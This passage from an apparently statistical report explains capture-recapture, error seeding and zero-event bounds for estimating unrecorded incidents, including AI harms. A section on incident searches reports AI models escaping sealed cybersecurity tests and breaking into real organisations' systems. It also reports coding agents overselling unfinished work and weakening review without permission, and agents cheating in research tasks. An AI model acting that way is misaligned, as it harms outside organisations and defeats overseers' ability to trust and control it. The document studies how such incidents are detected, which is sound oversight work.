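The odds ratio measures how strongly two lists depend on each other. Of the 60 errors in the regulator's file, 20 are in the insurer's file and 40 are not, so the odds are 1 to 2. For errors outside the regulator's file, the odds are 20 to U, where U is the unseen number. Independence makes the two odds equal, which gives U = 40. If the odds ratio is 3, errors in the regulator's file have three times the odds of being in the insurer's. The odds for the others are then 1 to 6, so U is 120 and the total is 200. In general, with an odds ratio of ω,

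U = ω × (A − C) × (B − C) / C

The number of unseen incidents is proportional to the odds ratio, but the two lists contain no information about that ratio. They provide three counts, but there are four unknowns: the total, the capture rate of each list and the odds ratio. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, points out that the analyst has to assume something about how the lists are related.

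An odds ratio of 3 can arise without any contact between the regulator and the insurer. Suppose there are 100 obvious errors, each with a 60% chance of entering each file, and 100 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Each file then contains about 70 errors, 37 of them shared, and the estimate is 132 instead of 200. The files are independent within each group, but the odds ratio over all 200 errors is 3.3, because an error in one file is probably an obvious one and so more likely to be in the other file too.

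Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct figure of 100 for each, but the analyst has to know which errors are obvious. Samuel and colleagues tried separate estimates by sex, type of road user, number of victims and number of vehicles, and the total ranged only from 364 to 396. This is mildly reassuring, but the check can't cover traits that neither the police nor the hospital recorded.

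The estimate can also be too high when cases on one list are less likely to appear on the other. Laboratories in Izmir tested dialysis patients for hepatitis C every two months, but none of these patients were among the cases reported to the health authority, and neither were any patients in gastroenterology units. Durusoy and Karababa left both groups out, which lowers Chapman's estimate from about 2,700 to 2,081.

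### Workplace injuries in Sweden

Swedish employers must report injuries at work to a national register. Workers can also claim directly from an insurance company owned by employers' organisations and trade unions. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sources for 2013. It counted two records as the same injury if they concerned the same person and were no more than a week apart.

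The register had 70,063 injuries and the insurer had 44,075. Since 31,189 injuries were in both, the two sources contained 82,949 different injuries. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives a total of about 99,010, which would leave 16,061 in neither source. But Kreshpaj and colleagues report 13,522 missing injuries, about 16% fewer.

The paper adjusts for age, sex and country of birth but reports that the adjusted results were close to the unadjusted ones, so the adjustment can't explain much of the gap. An arithmetical error probably explains much of it. The paper estimates that 22.6% of injuries are missing for workers in precarious jobs, 17.6% for a borderline group and 15.0% for everyone else. Multiplying these shares by the *recorded* injuries in each group gives 1,418 + 4,080 + 8,024 = 13,522, exactly the published figure. But they are shares of the estimated total, which includes the missing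 injuries. If 15% are missing, the recorded injuries are the other 85%, so the missing number is the recorded number times 0.15/0.85. Doing the same calculation with each group's share gives a total of about 16,200 missing injuries.

The slip doesn't affect the paper's main finding, which concerns the shares themselves. Injuries to precarious workers were 50% more likely to be missing from both sources than injuries to workers in standard jobs. The missing share also fell with severity, from 18.1% for injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care to 3.4% for those that led to a hospital stay.

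The strong link with severity came mostly from the insurer, which had 39% of the mildest injuries and 84% of the worst. The register's share rose only from 70% to 79%. Because the register was fairly close to equal capture across severity levels, estimating each level separately raises the estimate of missing injuries only slightly, to about 16,300.

Dependence could matter much more. A worker who tells the employer about an injury may well hear about the insurance in the same conversation, and one who fears losing their job may tell nobody. An odds ratio of 2 would double the missing number to about 32,000. The published 95% intervals don't account for this dependence. For workers in standard jobs, the interval for the missing share runs from 14.7% to 15.3%, and it is this narrow only because the samples are large. The study also leaves out self-employed people and firms with fewer than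 ten workers, because the insurer is unlikely to cover them.

### Kidney injuries in a French hospital

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, looked for kidney injuries caused by drugs at a university hospital in Amiens in the first half of 2019. They searched discharge data and patients' files and found 445 cases. The national pharmacovigilance database, which collects reports of suspected side effects, contained 36 cases from the same hospital and period. The two lists shared 27 cases, which implies a total of 593 (95% interval 485–702), including 139 on neither list.

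The database therefore contained 6.1% of the estimated cases, even though French health professionals are legally required to report side effects. An analyst who assumed the search of hospital files was complete would have calculated the same share, since 27/445 and 36/593 are both 6.1%. Capture-recapture changed only the estimated number of cases, from 445 to 593.

Reporting also depended on where the injury began. The database contained an estimated 10.5% of injuries that began before patients came to hospital, but only 3.0% of those that began during their stay. An injury that is the reason for admission is probably harder to overlook than one that develops during treatment for something else.

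The US and Dutch hospital studies found little sign that staff reported severe events more often, but in the French study the database included 19 of the 93 injuries in the most severe grade (20%), compared with 17 of the other 361 (5%). If the search of hospital files also missed mild cases more often than severe ones, the two lists aren't independent and the estimate of 593 is too low. Rey and colleagues couldn't test for this with only two lists, but they judged independence plausible because the department behind the hospital data doesn't usually report side effects.

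The table shows how the number of unseen cases changes with the odds ratio.

| | Recorded cases | Unseen, odds ratio 0.5 | Unseen, odds ratio 1 | Unseen, odds ratio 2 | Unseen, odds ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe errors (invented) | 80 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Swedish workplace injuries | 82,949 | 8,000 | 16,100 | 32,100 | 48,200 |
| French kidney injuries | 454 | 70 | 139 | 279 | 418 |

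An odds ratio of 3 raises the Swedish total by only about a third because the two sources already contained most injuries. When the lists contain only a small share of the cases, the estimated total grows almost in proportion to the odds ratio. If the files of 60 and 40 scribe errors had only 2 errors in common, the estimate would be 1,200 under independence and about 3,400 with an odds ratio of 3. Most AI harms are probably closer to this example than to the Swedish injuries.

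### Three or more lists

A third list can reveal dependence between the other two. Suppose the true number of scribe errors is 200 and the odds ratio between the regulator's and insurer's files is 3. A researcher finds 40 of these errors in court filings. Of those 40, 4 are in both files, 8 only in the regulator's, 4 only in the insurer's, and 24 in neither.

For these 40 errors, the researcher knows all four counts and can calculate the odds ratio between the regulator's and insurer's files, which is (4 × 24)/(8 × 4) = 3. Another warning sign is that different pairs of lists produce different estimates of the total. Pairing the court filings with either file gives 200, but pairing the two files with each other gives 120.

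Log-linear models turn this idea into a general method, which *drpop* credits to Fienberg (1972). Each incident belongs to one of eight cells, according to which lists include it, and the analyst can count all the cells except the one for incidents on no list. The model, as set out in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), describes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell:

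log(count) = γ₀ + γ₁r + γ₂i + γ₃c + γ₄ri + γ₅rc + γ₆ic + γ₇ric

Here r, i and c are 1 if the error is in the regulator's file, the insurer's file and the court filings, respectively, and 0 if not. The terms γ₁ to γ₃ reflect the size of each list, and γ₄ to γ₆ reflect the dependence between each pair of lists. The last term, γ₇, is the highest-order interaction, which allows the dependence between any two lists to differ according to whether an error is on the third.

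There are eight unknowns and seven counts, so the usual solution is to set γ₇ to zero. The unseen number is then

U = (on all three × only r × only i × only c) / (only r and i × only r and c × only i and c)

For the scribe errors, this gives (4 × 32 × 16 × 24)/(16 × 8 × 4) = 96. Adding the 104 errors on the three lists gives the correct total of 200.

No test can show whether γ₇ is zero. Setting it to zero leaves the model with seven unknowns for seven counts, so it fits any data perfectly. Any other fixed value of γ₇ would fit just as well but give a different number of unseen incidents. In the example, setting γ₇ to zero assumes that the odds ratio of 3, measured on errors in court filings, also applies to errors that never reached a court. If the odds ratio for those errors is 6, the number of unseen errors is 192.

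With three lists, an expert can at least discuss whether two odds ratios are likely to be equal. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that this becomes very hard with more lists, because the assumption then concerns ratios of odds ratios. Adding lists uncovers more incidents, but the estimate still depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

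Agreement between the estimates from different pairs of lists is also weak evidence that the lists are independent. In the earlier example with 100 obvious and 100 subtle errors, if a third list had the same capture rates, every pair would give an estimate of 132. A log-linear model with all the pairwise terms gives 154, which is still well below the true total of 200. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) identifies unequal chances of capture as a limitation of standard log-linear models. Another limitation is that they need at least one incident in every observable cell, which is a hard condition for small AI databases to meet.

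The estimates can also be very imprecise. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* (Quattrone, Donzelli and colleagues, 2020) combined disease notifications, laboratory results and hospital discharge records. These contained 904 different cases, only 28 of which were on all three lists. A model with all the pairwise terms estimated a total of 3,419 cases, with a 95% interval of 1,364 to 5,474.

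That total may be too high because some of the hospital patients probably didn't have pneumococcal infections, and the interval doesn't account for this. Of the 658 hospital records, 385 had the code for streptococcal blood poisoning, although there is a separate code for the pneumococcal kind. Patients with other infections could never match a laboratory list of pneumococcal cases, so including them would reduce the apparent overlap and raise the estimate. An AI incident database with many false records would cause the same problem.

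### Chao's lower bound

Chao's estimator (1984) gives a minimum instead of a best estimate. It uses only the number of incidents that appear exactly once, f₁, and the number that appear exactly twice, f₂. If incidents can pick up any number of reports, the unseen number is at least

U ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose each incident has its own average number of reports, μ, and that reports arrive independently. The expected numbers of incidents with zero, one and two reports are then the sums of e^(−μ), μe^(−μ) and μ²e^(−μ)/2 over all incidents. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum can't exceed the sum of e^(−μ) times the sum of μ²e^(−μ), which gives the bound. The bound equals the expected number of unseen incidents if μ is the same for all incidents, and is below it if μ varies.

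If 600 incidents have one report and 250 have two, at least 720 more would be missing. The bound is smaller for a fixed number of lists. It is f₁²/(3f₂) for three lists and f₁²/(4f₂) for two. In the example of obvious and subtle errors, the three-list bound gives a total of at least 141, while the true total is 200.

The version for a fixed number of lists also assumes that all the lists have the same capture rate. Durusoy and Karababa's results show how large the error can be when the rates differ. For hepatitis A, they had 560 laboratory cases and 587 reported ones, and Chapman's formula gave 1,852 cases while Chao's gave 1,858. For hepatitis C, they had 1,757 laboratory cases and only 89 reported ones, and Chapman's formula gave 2,081 cases while Chao's "lower bound" gave 11,359. When one list is about 20 times as long as the other, most cases appear on only one list even if the longer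 list is nearly complete.

An analyst could apply the bound to the AI Incident Database by counting the news reports attached to each incident. But contributors may stop looking for articles once an incident has one. This would inflate f₁, and the result might no longer be a lower bound.

### Applying the method to AI databases

There seems to be no published capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. The nearest work concerns software and testing. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes using the overlap between two teams of reviewers to estimate how many security flaws remain in a program. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a related method, Good-Turing estimation, to measure how much of a machine-learning system's working conditions its data have covered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper limit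 on the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. The two AI papers deal with kinds of situation or failure, not the number of people harmed, so a chatbot encouraging suicide in a million conversations might count as only one kind of failure.

The data for a rough estimate already exist. Allmendinger and colleagues linked the three public databases and found 2,872 incidents in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, and another 6,129 only in the OECD monitor. The estimate depends on how many of the 2,872 are also in the monitor. If 1,000 are, the formula gives a total of about 20,500 incidents since 2016. If 2,000 are, it gives about 11,700.

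Either figure would probably be too low, because all three databases rely mainly on news reports and so are likely to include the same widely reported incidents and miss the same unreported ones. The databases may also copy from each other. Allmendinger and colleagues could link some records by the AI Incident Database's incident numbers, which suggests that other curators use it as a source.

Matching errors could instead push the estimate upward. Allmendinger and colleagues set their software to keep records separate when in doubt. That is sensible for building a database, but missed matches reduce the overlap between lists, which raises a capture-recapture estimate. Before calling the result a lower bound, an analyst should check a sample of unmatched pairs by hand.

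Even a perfect estimate of this kind would only cover incidents with some chance of making the news. For example, Mengesha and colleagues looked at chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found six entries about individual people in the AI Incident Database and three individual cases in the OECD monitor. Chapman's formula gives a total of 6 if all three of the monitor's cases are also in the AI Incident Database, and 27 if none are. Mengesha and colleagues used usage data to estimate that there were 4 million harmful conversations in the US alone.

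These numbers are compatible because the 6 to 27 are cases that could have become news, and the overlap gives no information about conversations that couldn't. Other kinds of harm have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news stories are especially unlikely to cover technical incidents in which nobody dies, such as many current cases of AI systems scheming against their users.

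### Which lists would make an estimate credible

A credible estimate needs at least one list that doesn't depend on journalists. Court filings, insurance claims and regulators' files are the obvious candidates, but each is linked to news coverage in a different way.

Court filings are the easiest to get. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists an AI Litigation Database alongside the incident databases. But lawsuits against AI companies attract news coverage, and many of the OECD monitor's entries on self-harm are about the resulting lawsuits. Court filings and news reports therefore probably overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. This should improve its coverage, but the monitor could no longer be usefully compared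 with a list of court cases unless each entry shows its source.

Insurance claims could be more independent of the news, because insurers and their clients have little reason to publicise them. But a company that settles a claim quickly may keep the case out of the courts and the newspapers, which would reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too high. Claims are also confidential, and only some people harmed by an AI system can make them. The Swedish study worked because the insurer and the register used the same legal definition of an injury and the same personal identity numbers.

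Regulators' files could be the best list for serious harms, but hardly anyone outside the agencies can use them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, and California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. The definitions are also narrow. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, for instance, a loss of control over a model counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. Before comparing the regulators' list with another, the analyst would have to limit the other list to incidents that meet the same definition.

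Regulators wouldn't have to publish individual cases, though. A regulator with access to a news database and an insurer's claims could match the cases itself and release only the seven counts needed for a three-list model, for each type of harm and level of severity.

Robotaxi collisions would be a good place to start. California already has the companies' collision reports, the police have their own reports, and insurers have claims from the other drivers. Most collisions have an exact time and place, so matching them across lists is fairly easy. A company's reports and its own insurance claims would be a poor pair, because a scrape that the company overlooks would be missing from both. Claims by other drivers are better because someone outside the company files them, but they omit collisions in which the robotaxi hit a kerb, a pole or a parked car whose owner never found out who was responsible.

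## Testing detection with planted faults and repeated searches

An analyst who has no second list of incidents can create one by planting known incidents. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this for software in the early 1970s, and it became known as error seeding. Someone adds known faults to a program, and testers search it without knowing where the planted faults are. The share of planted faults they find estimates the share of real faults they find.

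Suppose testers find 40 of 50 planted faults, along with 20 real ones. Their recall on the planted faults is 80%, so the 20 real faults are probably about 80% of the total. That implies 20/0.8 = 25 real faults, five of them still hidden. In general, if the search finds f of s planted faults and y real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

N = y × s / f

The arithmetic is the same as in capture-recapture, with the planted faults in place of the marked fish.

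Five is the central estimate. With uniform priors on recall and on the number of real faults, the 90% interval for the number still hidden is 1 to 12. Planting thousands of faults instead of 50 would narrow this only to about 2 to 10, because even if recall is exactly 80%, the number of real faults the testers miss depends on chance.

Planting faults gets around the main obstacle to auditing rare errors. Auditors might have to check over a million notes to find 30 harmful errors by AI scribes, but a researcher could write 50 false entries in an afternoon. The false entries should go into copies of the notes rather than patients' files. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page from Simon Fraser University, quotes a warning about "the obvious risk of leaving them there". In its sample problem, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. This implies that there are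 300 real faults, 81 of them still hidden. The program also contains the 27 planted faults that the testers missed.

Error seeding measures only the filters that the planted cases pass through. Researchers cannot plant a fake death to see whether newspapers report it, so the method is mainly useful for measuring detection.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

The calculation assumes that testers are as likely to find a real fault as a planted one. If they find 80% of planted faults, the odds of finding a fault are 4 to 1, so if they have found 20 real faults, about 5 remain hidden. If the odds for real faults are half as good, about 10 remain hidden, and if they are a tenth as good, about 50 do.

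Detection rates for planted and real faults can differ greatly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs, using more than 80 years of computing time. Two of the target programs, a database and a tool for analysing network traffic, contained 132 planted bugs and 46 known real ones. The fuzzers found 83 of the planted bugs (63%) and none of the real ones. Error seeding would therefore have given an estimate of zero real bugs in programs that had at least 46.

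Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were too close to the code that ordinary inputs run through. Developers had also presumably fixed many of the easy bugs in these programs already, which makes the comparison harsh. But AI failures that nobody has noticed after months of use are probably also harder to spot than those a researcher would think of planting.

Sometimes the gap is much smaller. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI models reviewed hardware designs that contained either a real bug, written by a language model, or a planted one. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs, so recall was 94% for real bugs and 98% for planted ones. Using the planted-bug recall to estimate the total number of real bugs would give a figure only slightly too low. The estimate of missed bugs, however, would be too low by a factor of three, at about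 two for every 100 real bugs found when the actual number is about six.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared real faults with two kinds of planted ones. Experienced engineers wrote some by hand, and software produced the others, called mutants, by making small changes such as swapping an operator or deleting a statement. Tests caught mutants about as often as real faults but caught the handwritten faults less often. This evidence is fairly weak, because all 38 real faults came from one program and the handwritten ones came from seven others.

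*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, an older study, helps explain why the results differ so much. It used 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and produced 408 versions, each with one planted error. Some planted errors were very hard to find and others were not, even among errors of the same type, and real errors could also be very hard to find. Whether planted errors are easier to find than real ones on average therefore depends on which errors the researcher plants.

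In the experiment, a planted error also occasionally corrected a real one. A real fault can also hide a planted one. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives an example in which a program's real fault made it produce the same wrong output with or without the planted fault. One of the chapter's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

The chapter calls the assumptions behind error seeding "troubling", but still treats an estimate with known weaknesses as better than a guess. Its main advice is to base planted faults on data about real ones. For AI scribes, this would mean collecting the false entries that patients and doctors have already found, then planting similar ones in other notes.

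A researcher could also measure how much realism matters by grading planted faults for realism and reporting recall separately for each grade. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades planted bugs in machine-learning code from 1, for overt sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, to 5, for bugs that closely resemble honest mistakes. If a search finds 95% of the crudest bugs but only 60% of the most realistic ones, its recall on real bugs is probably closer to 60%, and might be lower. An analyst who is confident that planted faults are easier to find than real ones can also treat the measured recall as an upper limit. In the first example, recall on real faults would then be at most about 80%, and there would be at least about 25 real faults, before allowing for chance.

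Researchers also need to check that every planted fault is a real one. If a planted fault is harmless, testers who correctly ignore it will seem to have missed something. Most of the models in *RTLReviewBench* seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source until the researchers audited the simulations used to decide what counted as a bug.

### Hiding cases that are already known

Researchers can test a search without inventing faults by hiding some real cases and checking whether the search recovers them. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) did this with US crash files in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*. Police reports don't always show that a crash involved an animal, so the team used 4.9 million records from four states to train models that recognise wildlife collisions from other details, such as the time of day, the lighting and the number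 of vehicles.

To test the method, Bello and colleagues took the confirmed wildlife collisions in Colorado's file and relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of them as ordinary crashes. With half hidden, the recorded share of wildlife collisions was 1.91 percentage points too low, and the method estimated a gap of 1.89 points. With three-quarters hidden, the true gap was 2.86 points and the estimate was 2.84. In a second test, they retrained the model on the altered labels. With half of the cases hidden, the retrained model flagged 86% of the hidden ones.

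The first result is less impressive than it looks. The paper mentions retraining only for the second test, so the model in the first test had apparently learned from the correct labels. The model's estimate of the true share doesn't use the labels the researchers altered, so hiding more cases couldn't have changed it.

An agency that has always missed half of its wildlife collisions has only incomplete labels to train a model on. If the omissions are random, a model calibrated to those labels will give each crash about half the true probability of involving an animal. The probabilities will add up to roughly the recorded total, so the agency will conclude that it has missed almost nothing. A model trained in other states might avoid this problem, but it may not transfer well. When Bello and colleagues tried this, the estimate for Colorado was close (3.6%, against a recorded 3.8%), but the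 estimates for Iowa were between 1% and 3%, against a recorded 14%.

The 86% measures recall only for cases like the ones police had already recognised. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that the method will do worse if an agency misses a distinct kind of crash. It also can't find collisions that never led to a police report. They cite an estimate that road crews collect five to ten carcasses for every collision that leads to a police report.

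A similar test for AI scribes should hide whole categories of error as well as random individual errors. For example, a researcher could take software that screens a clinic's notes for false entries, remove every medication error from its training data, then check how many medication errors it finds. If recall for those errors falls from 86% to 30%, the software is mostly finding the kinds of error it has seen before, and it will probably miss most errors of a kind that nobody has reported yet.

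### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Repeating a search can also reveal what it missed. The AI developer Anthropic did this in 2026, though it hadn't planned to.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests, in which its Claude models try to break into the computers of a fictional organisation, usually with no connection to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had internet access by mistake and broke into a real organisation's systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

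Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from model training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found all four incidents again and no others as severe.

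The original review therefore found at most 75% of the incidents, and planted cases might not have revealed this. If Anthropic had added 50 fake incidents to the 141,006 transcripts and found every one, its recall would have looked close to perfect, even though the January incident wasn't in those transcripts. Planted cases need to be added where transcripts are first stored, so that they also test the decision about which transcripts to search.

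The second search found four out of four, but that is weak evidence of high recall. If a search finds each incident independently with probability q, it finds all four with probability q⁴. That probability is 5% when q is 0.47, so the one-sided 95% lower limit on recall is about 47%. At that recall, a search that found four incidents would typically have missed four or five more.

The table shows how the limit rises with the number of known cases, if the search finds all of them.

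| Known cases, all found | 95% lower limit on recall | Missed cases per 100 found, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 111 |
| 10 | 74% | 35 |
| 29 | 90% | 11 |
| 59 | 95% | 5 |
| 299 | 99% | 1 |

Recall is better estimated by counting the four incidents than the seven test runs they involved. Finding seven out of seven runs would raise the limit to 65%, but four of the runs repeated the same test against the same target, so a search that finds one will probably find the others. Anthropic also counts those four runs as a single incident.

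Even 47% is generous, because the people who designed the second search already knew about all four incidents. Each one involved a model reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off, and the designers made signs of internet access the first thing to look for. Such a search could easily find those four while missing most incidents of other kinds. The four are also probably easier to spot than average, since earlier searches had found them. Finding them again shows that the search works on similar incidents but gives very little evidence about its recall on others.

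As with the unflagged medical notes, reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage didn't flag would hardly help. Even if a sample of 100,000 contained no incidents, the rest could still contain about 14,000.

Planted transcripts would be far more informative. Someone outside the search team could write 59 fake incidents, varying the model, the target and the type of test, and add them to the stored transcripts. If the search found all 59, the lower limit on its recall for similar incidents would be 95%. METR would be well placed to do this because it has agreed to investigate the incidents and has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts.

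### Searching after an alarm and sampling routinely

Anthropic started looking for incidents only because of OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of US Representative Greg Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The affected organisations might not have caught them either. Anthropic reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

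Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. It doesn't give the sample size. If the sample was a random 5% of transcripts, it had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and the reviewing software would still have had to recognise the incident.

An alarm can lead to a thorough search of one place. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute then searched all 122 runs of the test, using software and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. With so few runs to check, recall was probably high.

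But staff chose this test for review after something had gone wrong in it, so 10 in 122 is not a fair estimate of how often such behaviour occurs across AISI's tests. A search of other tests would give a better estimate. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

Routine sampling avoids this bias by choosing what to review without regard to whether anything went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study done at the research organisation Transluce, applied this approach to 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. A language model checked each session for two kinds of misbehaviour: overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task complete, and weakening the review of the agent's work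 without the user's permission.

About 5,000 of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of these and severe weakening of review in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Pooling the two collections would give about 1% for each behaviour, which describes neither collection well. Routine sampling gives a rate for the sampled sessions, and applying it to other users requires the same care as applying one hospital's reporting rate to another.

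The judge's recall also affects the estimate. Zhang particularly wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases, and a judge that flags sessions cautiously tends to miss some real cases. If its precision were 95% and its recall 60%, the true rate of severe weakening of review in SWE-chat would be about 3% instead of 1.9%. A researcher could measure recall on overselling by editing the agent's final summary in some ordinary sessions to claim more than it had done, mixing these with unedited sessions, and counting how many of the edited ones the judge flags.

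The same kind of test could replace some of the guesswork in company reports. In another scan, Anthropic used Claude to look for cheating in about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research, and found attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of the cheating. If it planted 50 realistic attempts and the monitor found 45, that would support this view and put the estimate at about 43 transcripts with cheating (39 ÷ 0.9).

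A sample of a few thousand sessions is enough when one session in fifty goes wrong, but it is too small for failures as rare as break-ins. A random sample of 8,600 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have had only a 31% chance of including any of the six runs behind the first three incidents. For failures that rare, developers have to scan every session with software and use planted cases to estimate what share of failures the software misses.

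## What zero recorded catastrophes shows

There have been no major biological attacks in recent years, with or without help from AI. Murray and colleagues mention this as a rare case in which real-world data put an upper limit on an AI risk, because a very high risk would probably have led to an attack by now. The limit depends on how much exposure the record covers and how likely people were to notice an attack and trace it to AI.

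### The rule of three

If the record is complete and catastrophes follow a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−Eλ). The usual upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−Eλ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/E ≈ 3/E

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to readers of reports on operations with no complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but the rate could still be 2%.

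*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent (a substance that makes scans easier to read) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's rate of serious reactions is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. The old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 78% of groups that small.

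If each catastrophe has probability p of being recorded, the expected number of records over E units of exposure falls from Eλ to Eλp, where λ is the catastrophe rate. With zero records, the 95% upper limit on λ rises from about 3/E to 3/(Ep). For 100 units of exposure, the limit is 0.03 per unit if every catastrophe is recorded and 0.3 if only one in ten is.

Showing from a clean record alone that a system meets a strict safety target takes a huge amount of exposure. Murray and colleagues cite the FAA's requirement that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 aircraft flying non-stop for a year.

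A limit of 0.03 means that any higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record with no events, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.03, because that probability depends on the prior. The prior matters far more when there are no events to outweigh it. The Gamma prior with both parameters at 0.01 hardly affected the estimate for the register with 12 incidents, but for a register with none, it gives an upper limit about 900 times lower than a uniform prior does. Winkler and colleagues found similar disagreements between other supposedly neutral priors, and advise using real knowledge instead, such as the risk of the old contrast agent.

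An analyst who knows little about the catastrophe rate can use conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this method to safety-critical software. The analyst states a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the analyst is 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.003 per unit, and wants to know whether it is at most 0.03. The least favourable prior puts 80% of its weight at exactly 0.003 and 20% just above 0.03. After 100 units without a recorded catastrophe, the lower bound on confidence that the rate is at most 0.03 is 98% if the record is complete, but only 84% if each catastrophe has a 10% chance of being recorded (p = 0.1).

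### How much a zero should change a forecast

Suppose one model predicts an average of three catastrophes over some period and another predicts almost none. The table shows how strongly a count of zero favours the low-risk model, and what probability someone who started at 50% would still give the high-risk model.

| Recording probability | Chance of a zero count if the high-risk model is right | Odds in favour of the low-risk model | Remaining belief in the high-risk model |
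|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 4.5 to 1 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 1.35 to 1 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1.03 to 1 | 49% |

For the worst events, p should be close to 1. An AI scribe's error can sit unread in a patient's file for years, but everybody would notice thousands of sudden deaths. Abraham and colleagues have a category for types of AI harm with no known incidents, and they warn readers to treat it as absence of evidence, not evidence of absence. That is good advice for harms that people easily miss, but a zero count for a catastrophe that nobody could miss is evidence of absence, and odds of 20 to 1 are fairly strong evidence.

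But people could notice a catastrophe without recognising that AI had a part in it. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack and then deleted the conversation, investigators might never find out. The lack of biological attacks avoids this problem, because if there were none at all, none used AI. Blackouts, market crashes and wars also happen without AI, so a count of zero caused by AI is reliable only if people correctly identified the cause of each one.

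Doubt about attribution also limits how strong the evidence can get. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody could trace this type of catastrophe to AI, and an 80% chance that investigators always would. The high-risk model then gives a zero count a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%, and the odds against that model are about 4 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. More exposure can't raise the odds above 5 to 1, because there is still a 20% chance that the count would stay at zero however many catastrophes AI caused.

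### A short record of a changing technology

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If that is the relevant exposure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which rules out almost no forecast that people take seriously. Lowering the limit to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

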